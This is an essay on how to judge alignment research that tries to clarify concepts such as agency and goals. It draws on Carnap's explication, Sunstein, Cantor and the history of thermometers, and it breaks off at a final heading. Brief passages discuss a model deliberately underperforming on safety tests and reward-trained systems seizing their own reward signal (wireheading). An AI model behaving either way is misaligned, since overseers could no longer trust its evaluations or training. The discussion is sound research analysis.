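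A commenter on adamShimi's work objected that much deconfusion research starts when somebody notices that people are using a word in conflicting ways and relying on contradictory intuitions. People can want to fix that without having a particular use in mind. The commenter was willing to count being able to talk coherently about a subject as an application, but then every plan has that application. The commenter also held that a complete deconfusion will lend itself to a natural formalisation, and that writing one down is a good check on understanding even if the formalism has no further use. adamShimi accepted almost all of this, adding only that many applications don't need a complete deconfusion.

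Both of them seem to be right, but about different stages of the work. A researcher who contradicts herself about agents, or switches between two meanings of "goal" without noticing, has a problem whatever her plan is. Both faults are on adamShimi's list of the signs of confusion. The list also includes having intuitions that cover only a tiny fraction of the cases a concept should apply to, and which cases it should apply to can depend on the plan. Judges with rival plans can therefore agree that the research has cleared up a confusion and still disagree about whether the new concept is the one they needed.

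John Wentworth's advice could help show whether one concept will work for everybody. He suggests formalising the concept for a single use first, then applying what was learned to other uses, and finally trying to unify the results. He generally doesn't expect a good deconfusion from fewer than three uses, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. The uses should feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon.

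Rival plans already provide such uses. A theorist needs a definition of "goal" that a designer can write into an agent. Someone who studies trained models needs one that picks out something in a network and can be used to predict what the model will do in new situations. Someone who drafts a ban on dangerous systems needs one that an inspector can apply. A single definition that meets all three needs with small adjustments would be good evidence that the plans share a concept. If the three definitions remain different, researchers have three useful definitions but no shared subgoal, which would not surprise anyone who accepts Wyeth's comparison of agency with biological life.

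### Agreeing on a verdict but not on the reasons

John Stuart Mill thought that people who differ in their ultimate standard often agree about "secondary ends". The legal scholar Sunstein (1994) opens his lecture, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, with the passage where Mill says this. Sunstein argues that judges who disagree on basic principles decide cases together by reaching *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people agree on a result and a modest explanation for it, but not on any deeper theory.

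One of his examples concerns endangered species. Some people want to protect them out of duty to nature, some because they help keep ecosystems stable, and some because obscure species may yield medicines. All of them can support the same law. In another example, the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, and had no evidence detailed enough to set sentences by deterrence, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past practice.

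In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) notes that people can agree on an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. Everyone knows that murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. Similarly, researchers may agree that they should become less confused about agency, but a panel can't use that agreement to grade a paper. Sunstein also describes how, in legal practice, people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. A panel could do the same by asking whether a new definition handles ten named examples better than the old one.

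Sunstein warns, however, that people can agree on a bad rule, and that the commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. People who agree on a verdict may also disagree on a ranking. If the conservationists had to decide which species to save first, one might choose a plant that could contain a drug, while another might choose an insect that pollinates half the valley.

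*Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends *incompletely theorized agreements* in AI policy between people who worry about near-term harms from AI and people who worry about long-term ones, when their underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. It also describes what can go wrong. Nobody may know when the agreement will break down, and a premature deal may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits them to nothing, when they needed a certification scheme with named tests. An agreement to fund "less confusion about agency" could easily be too vague in the same way.

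Scientists, too, can work together without agreeing on what the work is for. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) is a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to understand the environment's role in evolution. *Boundary Objects*, a short introduction to the idea, points out that the university's administrators and the collectors and trappers who supplied specimens each had different concerns.

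Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success partly to the *boundary objects* these groups shared. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but robust enough to stay recognisable to all of them. The museum's boundary objects included California's species of birds and mammals. Star and Griesemer attribute the rest of the success to Grinnell's precise methods for collecting and preserving specimens, which meant that a specimen could be good evidence for him whatever its collector thought about evolution.

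Star (2010) complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that later users of the boundary object concept tended to remember the flexibility and forget the rest. The word "agency" is flexible, but that doesn't make it a good candidate. A definition of an agent would be a better one if theorists could prove things about it and experimenters could adapt it to a particular network, while both could still tell that they were using the same definition. Even then, it would support only the benefit claim, since Grinnell and a trapper could cooperate without agreeing on which specimen mattered most.

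Fernand0, who writes on LessWrong, warned in 2026 that people can agree for incompatible reasons. The example is an argument that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding because the field contains some "bunk" and part of that bunk would be more valuable with more empirical grounding. Fernand0 imagines that Alice, who thinks agent foundations can succeed without experiments, and Bob, who thinks there is no real field there at all, both accept the premises but reject the conclusion. Alice accepts that there is some bunk because a young field is bound to have failures, while Bob thinks the field is full of it. Alice agrees that experiments would improve part of the bunk because she thinks that part never belonged in the field, while Bob agrees because he thinks it is the only part worth saving.

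*Agent foundations* lists a companion post in which Fernand0 calls the demand for empirical grounding a "meaningless valley of compromise", arguing that the field is either possible without experiments or not coherent. That seems too strict, because theorists could learn from experiments which of their definitions apply to anything. But the warning about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on Fernand0's argument.

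The conservationists' different reasons do little harm because they only need to pass a law. Alice and Bob's reasons matter because they are supposed to draw a further conclusion from what they agree on. Like the conservationists, a panel voting on whether to publish a paper can agree for different reasons. But those reasons matter if the panel treats the vote as a sign that its members would back the author's next project. Before the panel treats the vote that way, each member should say what change to the paper would have made them vote against it.

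### When clarity does harm

The arithmetic so far assumes that reducing confusion is never bad. Some people, including Wei Dai, think it can be, because a better theory of agents might help companies build powerful AI before anyone can make it safe. A supporter of a halt who shares this worry might change the gain in the table of three plans from 1 to −2, which would make even the benefit claim false.

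The effect on rankings is worse, because two judges can rank all results in opposite orders. Suppose each point of clarity in a result adds 0.5 to safety but also takes some away by speeding up AI. A judge who puts the loss at 0.2 per point has a net weight of 0.3, and prefers a result that scores 8 for clarity to one that scores 5. A judge who puts the loss at 0.7 has a net weight of −0.2, values the same results at −1.6 and −1, and so ranks clearer results lower.

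The likelihood of harm depends partly on what a theory of agency would contain. In the comments on his post, Wyeth says people usually assume, without saying so, that the core of the theory is whatever someone would need to build a recursively self-improving agent. If so, success in agent foundations would be rather alarming. But he suspects that current machine learning could produce such an agent with very little theory, and notes that self-improving systems derived from theory tend to be impractical by comparison. He also doubts that more practical versions would be enough for safety, because even an agent with a sound theoretical justification tends to become opaque as it runs. A result that made theory-derived agents practical could therefore make AI more capable without making it much safer.

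Judges can handle some of this disagreement by scoring the risk of acceleration separately. If one result is at least as good as another on every other criterion and no more helpful to people who want to build more capable AI, someone who fears acceleration and someone who doesn't can both prefer it. An account of what it means for a system to accept correction might pass this test when compared with a new learning algorithm. A general theory of agents is less likely to pass, because its generality makes it usable by everyone who builds agents.

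Proposers who expect a theory exact enough to design an agent with should explain why others wouldn't use it first for something dangerous. Those who say their work is too abstract to speed anything up should explain how it will still make AI safer. The second group may have a good answer if their aim is to help people avoid mistakes. For instance, it is hard to see how clearing up the confusion about unplugging a dangerous AI would help anyone build one.

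## Judge a new definition by the standards of conceptual clarification

Judges who disagree about plans can still assess whether a definition is good, and they can start before anyone has found a use for it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap explained how in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept (the *explicandum*) with a more exact one (the *explicatum*).

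The first step is to make clear, informally, which concept needs replacing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives the example of Alfred Tarski, who defined "true" as it occurs in "true sentence" and left "true friend" alone. It usually helps to list some cases where the word clearly applies and some where it clearly doesn't. The second step is to state explicit rules for using the new concept. Because the old concept is vague, it has no single correct replacement, so Carnap asks how well the new one does on four criteria:

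- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although "considerable differences are permitted".
- *Exactness*: the rules for its use are explicit and connect it to a system of other concepts.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state many general claims, such as empirical laws or logical theorems.
- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

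Carnap gives the example of "fish", which in everyday speech once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that excludes whales, which Carnap calls *piscis*. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) simplifies the definition of *piscis* to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" and points out that it would be an improvement even if it were just as vague as "fish". Zoologists prefer *piscis* because they can make more statements that are true of every animal it covers.

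Warmth is another of Carnap's examples. People first sorted things into warm and cold, then compared them, and eventually measured their temperature. Pinder (2018) applies the criteria to this example in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*. The concepts of warmth and temperature are similar because when one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature. Thermometers supply exact rules for applying the concept of temperature. Temperature is fruitful because it appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, and both the rules and the laws are simple.

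### What a judge can check without knowing the use

Exactness is the easiest criterion to check. For Brun, it requires that a new concept be unambiguous, not lead to contradictions, and be no vaguer than the concept it replaces. No other merit makes up for failing either of the first two requirements. A judge can check all of this in the paper itself, for instance by checking whether "agent" means the same in the theorem as in the definition. If two careful readers apply the definition to the same system and get different answers, it is not exact enough, regardless of anyone's views on AI safety.

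To check similarity, a judge needs a list of cases. Suppose someone proposes that a system is an agent if its behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning a rule that assigns a score to each possible history. This is exact and simple. But let h* be the history that the system actually produced, and consider the function

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a definition counts a system as an agent if it maximizes some utility function. Every system then qualifies, even a rock, because we can choose a utility function that gives the highest possible score to whatever the system does. A judge with no opinion about how to align AI can return this definition for revision and ask for a limit on which utility functions count.

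The purpose of a definition also affects similarity, because it helps determine which cases matter. Botanists' definitions of "berry" exclude strawberries and include bananas, which is fine in botany but useless in a kitchen. Brun argues that no general rule about which things a concept covers can serve as a test of similarity. Mathematicians have defined the number two as the set {{∅}} and as the set {∅, {∅}}. It can't be both, but either set can be used in its place. A new concept is similar enough to the old one if it can replace it in the relevant contexts.

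People with rival plans for using a definition of agency will probably agree that someone planning a holiday is an agent and a rock is not. They may disagree about a company, an ant colony or a thermostat. A judge can therefore test the definition on the clear cases immediately, but has to ask its author which disputed cases it is meant to settle, and why.

Even a clear case can be open to revision. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water around them, so the simplified definition of *piscis* might exclude them. Zoologists would sooner change the definition than conclude that these tuna aren't fish. They accepted that conclusion about whales because removing whales left a group whose members had more in common, a benefit that removing tuna wouldn't bring. So a judge can't always tell from similarity alone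 whether a surprising classification is a discovery or a mistake.

### Theorems as a substitute for use

Carnap doesn't mention practical applications in his account of fruitfulness. This is convenient for deconfusion research, because a definition that supports many theorems would be fruitful even if engineers never needed it.

The number of theorems is a poor measure, however, since any definition has infinitely many logical consequences. Even the bad definition of an agent supports a general theorem, that everything is an agent. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) suggest a better standard in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*. They take Carnap to mean that a fruitful concept produces results that the old concept could not produce, or could produce only with much more difficulty. A judge can ask for one such result and check whether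 it connects the new concept to something people already wanted to understand, even if nobody has a plan for using the concept.

Pinder thinks Carnap's account of fruitfulness is too narrow. Astronomers redefined "planet" after they discovered Eris, an object more massive than Pluto. The new concept seems to have been fruitful because it helped them classify objects in a principled way, although it doesn't appear in any law. Pinder would judge fruitfulness by the aims that led people to introduce the concept. This seems right, but it means that judges with different aims can expect to agree only on whether a concept is fruitful for a particular purpose, such as proving what an idealised learner will eventually do.

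Dutilh Novaes and Reck find some support in psychology for the idea that a concept that is fruitful within a theory is also likely to be useful outside it. In psychology, simple formulas often predict better than experts. In a typical study from a 1954 review by Paul Meehl, counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes and reading their school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

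This is good evidence that exactness can be useful in practice. But the psychologists knew the formula worked because they could check it against the students' actual grades at the end of the year. Proving twenty theorems about agents shows that the concept is good to reason with, but it involves no comparable test. The theorems are evidence of practical use only to the extent that their assumptions hold, at least roughly, for systems that somebody might build. The gas law described gases people already had, but nobody will ever have an agent with the unlimited computing power that some theorems assume.

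### The charge of changing the subject

P. F. Strawson (1963) objected that explication can't solve philosophical problems about ordinary concepts, because it replaces the concepts that caused the trouble. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder reconstructs the objection with a story about a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both, and there seems to be no reason to side with either person, so the plate seems to be neither. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, since a thermometer can show that one of them is wrong. But we still don't know which step in the original argument was mistaken, or why it was convincing. Similarly, defining "wanting" as returning a quantity to a set value gives a clear answer for thermostats and perhaps for chatbots,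 but it may do little to help someone who wonders whether a chatbot really wants anything.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, thinks this misses the point because Strawson's inquirer has a problem about an ordinary concept, whereas the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives.

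Maher replies that an exact concept can help to answer the original question. Trying to restate the question often reveals that it was ambiguous or incomplete. If the new concept agrees with the old one in other cases, its answer in this case is some evidence about the old one. People can also translate a proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces them. Maher applies this to Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G makes "All F are G" more probable. Restating the claim shows that Nicod left out the background evidence. Maher then proves that an exact version of the claim is false when there is no background evidence, and shows that the proof also makes sense in everyday terms.

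Pinder notes that this method needs both concepts, because without the old one there is nothing to translate back into. Strawson's complaint applies most strongly to people who discard the old concept entirely.

Alignment researchers are often more like the bacteriologist than Strawson's inquirer. They want to know what powerful machines will do, and don't mind much whether their concept matches the English word "agent". The objection matters more when they report their results. If a paper proves something about "agents" in a technical sense, readers may believe the result applies to every system they would call an agent. A judge should therefore ask for the main result in ordinary words, with a statement of how the technical sense differs from the ordinary one.

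Dutilh Novaes and Reck see a deeper difficulty, which they call the "paradox of adequate formalization". A formal account has to be faithful to the informal idea, or it is an account of something else, but it also has to reveal something the informal idea did not, or it is pointless. They think the new knowledge comes from the mismatch between the two concepts, so similarity and fruitfulness conflict. They consider calling this a trade-off, but insist that the conflict is stronger than that.

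The word "trade-off" seems strong enough. Brun observes that a new concept may cover exactly the same things as the old one and still be fruitful, because it belongs to a system in which people can derive general claims. The new knowledge then comes from its connections with other concepts. When a definition departs from ordinary usage, its author should be able to say what the change achieves, as zoologists can for whales.

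### Concepts made for a purpose

Explication is meant to advance a theory, while *conceptual engineering* is a broader term for assessing and improving concepts for any purpose. Sally Haslanger (2000), for example, asked what purpose feminists and anti-racists need concepts of gender and race to serve. She proposed defining women, roughly, as people whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that it associates with a female role in reproduction. Such a definition could differ greatly from ordinary usage and still succeed if it helped people understand and fight injustice.

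Katharine Jenkins (2016) objected that Haslanger's definition leaves out some trans women, and that a feminist concept should include them. She suggested using two concepts, one for gender as a social position and one for gender as an identity. Neither Haslanger nor Jenkins had to be wrong about any fact, because the disagreement came from using one concept for two purposes.

Science is not exempt from this. De Benedetto (2024) argues that several important theoretical concepts in science are built around human goals. Carnap, too, found two jobs behind one word when he tried to say what it means for evidence E to confirm a hypothesis H. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it may mean that H is likely given E,

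P(H | E) > t, for some threshold t,

or that E makes H more likely than it was,

P(H | E) > P(H).

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and some evidence lowers the probability of H from 0.99 to 0.95. The evidence confirms H in the first sense but counts against it in the second. People had mixed the two senses and derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap admitted in his second edition that he had also mixed them in places.

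When purposes conflict, a judge should first ask whether one word is being used for two concepts. This might happen with "goal" if a theorist and the drafter of a ban both rely on it. Giving each concept its own name takes little effort. If two people want the concept for the same job but weight its virtues differently, a second name won't help, because their disagreement is about the weights in their plans.

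In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone has much control over what words mean. Even an excellent definition may fail to catch on, or may change as people adopt it. That is a good reason to assess a definition separately from its chances of adoption, and to be suspicious of any plan that depends on the whole field using a word in a new way.

### How thermometers improved without a correct one to copy

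A judge may worry that nobody can tell whether a definition of agency is improving without already knowing what agency is. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists dealt with the same problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to compare its expansion with its real temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

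People first judged temperature by touch. The first instruments had no numbers and showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, and people trusted them because they mostly matched what people felt. Later, people began using the instruments to correct touch. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument gives one reading.

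To put a numerical scale on a thermometer, scientists needed fixed points, such as the temperature of boiling water. But the boiling point varied with the pressure and even with the vessel, and they could discover this only by using the instruments they hoped to calibrate. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault wanted to choose between types of thermometer without relying on a disputed theory of heat, so he checked whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers gave similar readings even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air.

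Regnault's test could rule out bad thermometers, but it could not prove that air thermometers were right, since instruments can agree and all be wrong. Chang calls the whole process "epistemic iteration", in which each stage relies on an imperfect standard and produces a result good enough to correct that standard. Researchers could likewise use their intuitions about agents to choose a first definition, then give up a few of those intuitions where the definition contradicts them.

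A thermometer can surprise its maker because its readings don't depend on what anyone hopes. Research without measurements, however, needs another source of surprise, such as proof. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others defined "computable" in very different ways, then proved that their definitions covered exactly the same functions. This is about as close as pure theory gets to Regnault's test. If independently motivated definitions of agency converged in the same way, that would be good evidence that they captured something real, although they might still share a mistaken assumption.

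Another source is a requirement set in advance. Tarski held that any adequate definition of truth must imply every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", and his own definition could have failed this test.

Without such tests, progress is harder to distinguish from drift. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace the idea of a deductive argument from debates in ancient Greece to Aristotle's definition, and from there to his formal system. Each step made the concept more exact but left something out, and no instrument could show whether the gain was worth the loss. The first step excluded arguments from analogy and example, and the second excluded everything but arguments with two premises, built from four forms of sentence.

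Michael Strevens (2019) is more optimistic, arguing that the cycle of proposing a definition, finding counterexamples and revising it can converge on the facts even if all the beliefs it starts from are false. Andow (2020), in *How to vindicate the armchair*, accepts much of this picture but says it doesn't vindicate the method. Someone lost in the woods may guess correctly which way is north more than half the time, but should still use a compass if there is one. Likewise, refining a definition of agency by argument may well work, but researchers can also test the definition on animals and trained models, and those who choose not to should explain what they gain by it.

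### A checklist for a definition of agency

Brun divides Carnap's method into four steps: identify the task, set the conditions that a good definition must meet, introduce the definition, and assess it. His example is Friedrich Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, which is meant to put minerals in order and make them easy to identify. A good definition should therefore count diamond as harder than most other minerals, never count each of two minerals as harder than the other, and cover every mineral even if it is imprecise. The definition is that x is harder than y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark. It meets these conditions very well, apart from minor trouble with minerals that scratch more easily in one direction than another.

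Brun's order helps because people are tempted to choose the conditions after seeing the definition. He allows that people often have to revise the conditions later, in which case they should record what they changed. The checklist below adapts his recipe to agency.

| Check | What to ask | Does the answer depend on the intended use? |
|---|---|---|
| Old concept | Which sense of "agent" does the definition replace, and what are some clear agents and non-agents? | Partly, because the use affects which sense matters |
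| Job | Which questions should the new concept help to answer, and within which theory? | Yes, but the use can be purely theoretical |
| Consistency | Is the definition free of contradictions, and does "agent" keep one meaning throughout? | No |
| Exactness | Do people who apply it separately to the same ten systems get the same answers? | No |
| Triviality | Does it count a rock as an agent, or exclude everything that could exist? | Hardly |
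| Similarity | Where does it disagree with the clear cases, and what does each disagreement buy? | The first half doesn't, but the second does |
| Fruitfulness | Which result was out of reach with the old concept, and do its assumptions hold for any real system? | No, but the value of the result does |
| Translation | What does the main result say in ordinary words, and is it still convincing? | No |
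| Rivals | Is it better than the best existing definition for the same job? | Yes, unless it is at least as good on every criterion |

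## Test whether people have become less confused

A definition can pass every check on that list and still leave people arguing about agency as before, so a judge also has to test whether people have become less confused.

### Signs of confusion

Confused people often can't say what they are confused about, though other people can see the symptoms. adamShimi notes that anyone who could state the confusion precisely would already have begun to clear it up.

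One symptom of confusion is a word that changes meaning partway through an argument. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives an example from research on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A well-known paper on the method leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning, yet its title states that the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues stress that such ambiguity attracts attention and money, so it may reflect good marketing rather than confusion. A judge can ask the author to replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs. If the argument then fails, it depended on a meaning that the definition doesn't support, whether or not the author knew.

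The lack of an agreed definition is not in itself a symptom of confusion, because people can understand one another if they say which meaning they are using. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes a 1999 textbook's statement that "agent" had no universally accepted definition even then.

A dispute that no finding could settle is a worse sign. Suppose a developer makes a language model better at recognising its own situation. That might prevent some blunders, but it might also help the model to underperform on safety tests on purpose. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) suggests studying this possible conflict. Two people could agree that both things had happened and still argue about whether the model was now better aligned, and no experiment would resolve their disagreement. A judge can detect such disputes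 by asking each side what finding would change its mind.

People may also draw contradictory conclusions from premises that they all accept, as mathematicians once did about infinity.

Ignorance is a different problem, and adamShimi sets aside the kind of confusion that a good textbook would cure.

### Eight plus infinity

As a ten-year-old, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. Written out, the puzzle is:

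8 + ∞ = ∞

8 + ∞ − ∞ = ∞ − ∞

8 = 0

Galileo described a related paradox. The squares 1, 4, 9 and so on are only some of the positive integers, so there seem to be fewer squares than integers. But every positive integer n has exactly one square, n², so there seem to be just as many. *Counting Infinities* (2014) traces the paradox to two principles that hold for finite collections: a collection is larger than any part of it that leaves something out, and two collections are the same size if their members pair off one to one. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" apply only to finite quantities.

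In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle and turned it into a definition: two collections are the same size exactly when their members can pair off. To apply it to Soares's puzzle, take the positive integers and add eight new objects, a₁ to a₈. Then pair the enlarged collection with the original one:

a₁ → 1, a₂ → 2, …, a₈ → 8, and n → n + 8 for every positive integer n.

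Nothing is left over on either side, so adding eight objects has not changed the size. Subtraction fails because the result depends on which objects we remove. If we remove all the positive integers, nothing remains. If we remove only those above 8, eight remain, and if we remove the even ones, infinitely many remain. Each time, we removed a collection of the same infinite size. So "∞ − ∞" has no single value, and the second line of the puzzle doesn't mean anything.

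Cantor's definition also let him ask whether all infinite collections are the same size, and prove that they aren't. Given any list of infinite decimals, we can construct a decimal that isn't on it. Its first digit is 5, unless the first decimal on the list has a 5 there, in which case it is 6. We choose its second digit in the same way, using the second digit of the second decimal, and so on. The new decimal differs from every decimal on the list in at least one place, so no list can include them all, and there are more decimals than positive integers.

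Cantor answered that question, but he arguably replaced the question of whether there are fewer squares than integers. Parker (2008), in *Philosophical Method and Galileo's Paradox of Infinity*, argues that a question may have no determinate answer until somebody revises the concepts in it, and that Cantor did something close to this. Unlike Cantor's theory, the modern theory of *numerosities* keeps the principle that the whole is larger than the part, and allows two collections to differ in size even if their members pair off. On this theory there are fewer squares than integers, and adding eight objects to an infinite collection makes it larger by exactly eight. Easwaran (2025), in *Supplement to Infinity*, writes that numerosities have much better-behaved arithmetic than Cantor's numbers, but that this doesn't settle whether they are fruitful. According to Massas (2024), in *A New Way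 Out of Galileo's Paradox*, such theories have renewed interest in whether Cantor's solution was the only possible one.

An examiner therefore shouldn't judge confusion only by whether a student answers "infinity" to "What is 8 plus infinity?" A student who has memorised that answer may be as confused as Soares was at ten, while one who answers "eight more than infinity" isn't confused if she can name the principle she is keeping and the one she is giving up. People who prefer different theories can still agree that the confusion arises because the everyday idea of size combines two principles that conflict for infinite collections.

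### Five tests

Nate Soares points out that he was never as good a mathematician as Cantor, but could think coherently about infinity by the age of 20 because deconfusion can pass from one person to another. This suggests testing newcomers. Before the lesson, the judge writes the questions, including some that experts used to get wrong. Half the newcomers, chosen at random, learn the new concept, while the rest spend the same time on the best older account. Someone who doesn't know who learned what then marks their answers and their reasons. The comparison group is needed because the older account might improve people's answers just as much.

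The results may also depend on who takes the test. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 9% worked on AI safety. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals often seek the same things, such as resources. So a concept could make the safety community much less confused without reaching most of the people who build AI.

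Another test is for two people who disagree. Each writes out the other's argument, and the other corrects it until they would be happy to sign it. Then each separately writes down the question they think their disagreement depends on. If they write the same question, they understand each other, even if neither has changed their mind.

Old paradoxes are useful because nobody could have designed them to suit the new concept. A judge can ask several researchers, separately, which step goes wrong in the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills, and to predict which variations of the puzzle will still cause problems. A solution should also explain the problem it removes. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* calls a solution ad hoc if it lacks an explanation or doesn't diagnose the problem. For example, a programmer could make the agent pick a bill at random once in every thousand choices. The probability of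 taking the five would no longer be zero, so the formula for what follows from an action would work again, but this wouldn't explain what the agent is comparing when it compares its options.

Teams can also formalise a concept independently and then try to prove that their versions are equivalent, as mathematicians did for computability. They should start from different intuitions and not share drafts until they finish. If the concept is agency and the versions differ, the teams should look for the simplest system that is an agent under only one version. A difference doesn't prove that anyone is confused. Cantor's cardinality and numerosity are different measures of the size of infinite sets, but both are clear, and mathematicians know where they differ.

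Finally, people can classify new cases separately and compare their answers. This is the easiest test to quantify, though its results are among the easiest to misread.

### Handles, languages and translations

The right test depends partly on what the research is supposed to give people. adamShimi describes three kinds of conceptual tool. A *handle* explains the confusing concept in clearer terms. It is often a definition, but it can be a list of examples or a story, such as Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes how alignment might go wrong. A *language* supplies the basic terms people use to build handles, and he counts two of MIRI's mathematical frameworks, Cartesian Frames and Finite Factored Sets, as languages. A *translation* links a confusing subject to a better understood one, as Claude Shannon's master's thesis did by connecting electronic circuits with Boolean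 logic.

| Tool | adamShimi's check | How a judge could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | Does it fit the original intuitions, and does it help with the application? | Ask people who had no part in writing it to apply it to new cases |
| Language | Can people use it to build the handles that motivated it? | Get a list of those handles in advance, and see how many exist two years later |
| Translation | Is it a good handle, or does it help to build one? | Carry over a known result from the better understood subject, and see whether it holds |

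He argues that these checks make deconfusion easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research, since results can be checked against both the intuitions and the application. That is plausible for handles but less so for languages, because a researcher who proposes one can always say that the handles will come later.

He also warns that anyone with some practice can produce a formal definition. The hard part is showing that it captures the concept and that the same argument wouldn't support a different definition just as well. A judge could test this by giving the argument, without the definition, to another mathematician and seeing what definition they produce.

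### Builder and Breaker

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes a routine for finding counterexamples, which Demski took from a document about getting AI systems to report what they know. One person, the Builder, argues for a conclusion from a few explicit assumptions. Another, the Breaker, looks for a case in which the assumptions hold but the conclusion fails, or for a plausible case in which an assumption is false. The Builder then repairs the argument or adds an assumption, and the process repeats. Demski treats the game as cooperative, and a helpful Breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out many similar proposals at once.

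Definitions can go through the same process. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* considers agents that search over their possible actions and choose the one that does best on some measure of goodness. Suppose a Builder defines goal-directedness that way. A Breaker can reply with an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter "A", which fits the definition but doesn't seem to have a goal. The Breaker can add that many humans are goal-directed although their brains contain no built-in goal for choosing actions. The Builder can rule out the letter "A" agent by requiring the measure to depend on what the actions achieve, but the definition would still exclude those humans.

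A judge can learn something from how the objections change. Demski thinks a fiddly technical objection is a good sign, because a Breaker who thought the whole idea was doomed should have produced a counterexample to the idea itself. He also recommends noticing which words repeatedly cause trouble. If confusion about "optimization" or "agent" stalls one safety argument after another, that is a reason to work on that concept.

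The routine can also mislead bystanders. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research may conclude that researchers are confident that AI systems trained with rewards will seize control of their own reward signal ("wirehead"). Demski says this mistakes a Breaker's move for a prediction. The Breaker's point is that the rewards can't rule out wireheading, since a system that wants the reward itself may do just as well in training as one that wants what its trainers intended.

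In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the routine encourages people to treat speculative dangers as settled, and so to retreat into a tiny and contorted set of solutions. Demski admitted that he didn't understand part of the criticism. He laid out his reasoning in steps so that Turner could identify the bad one, then guessed that Turner's whole point might be that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty. Turner replied that this was most of it. They then found a narrower question, which Demski called a crux, about whether some measure of simplicity would filter out systems that model their own training. They didn't settle it, but they had largely passed the test of stating each other's claims.

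### Passing without understanding

People who share a vocabulary may seem to share an understanding. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives the example of "mechanistic interpretability", a name for research on the inner workings of models, which has several competing meanings from different disciplines. People could use the phrase fluently with each other without discovering that they mean different things by it. To check for this, a judge can forbid the new terms and ask each person what follows in a particular case.

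Agreement may also come from deference. If a respected researcher says that ant colonies are agents and twenty colleagues repeat it, the judge has heard only one independent opinion. People should answer separately, before any discussion. The teacher can also put a deliberate mistake in the lesson, attribute it to someone eminent, and see who objects.

It is harder to notice that researchers have adopted a formalism too early, because the formalism does make their answers more consistent. Someone writes down a rough definition of a goal, and others start proving theorems about it instead of checking whether it fits what they meant by a goal. One precaution is to look for cases that the definition should settle clearly but doesn't, such as a system that, under the definition, pursues a goal only slightly more than the opposite goal. Another is to build several toy models that contradict one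 another, so that researchers can't adopt one without thinking further. These precautions are for people who feel safest with equations. People who distrust equations may need to write more of them, because an idea has to be precise before anyone can find a counterexample to it.

Readers can mistake difficult mathematics for insight. Someone who spends three weeks on a proof may feel they have learned something deep about agents when they have mostly learned measure theory. Cantor's pairing requires little more than counting, and many formal definitions in alignment need only graphs or basic probability. Harder mathematics may be essential for working out what a definition implies, but it isn't evidence that the definition fits what it is meant to describe. The judge can ask the reader to name a real system they would now describe differently and explain why.

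### A small before-and-after study

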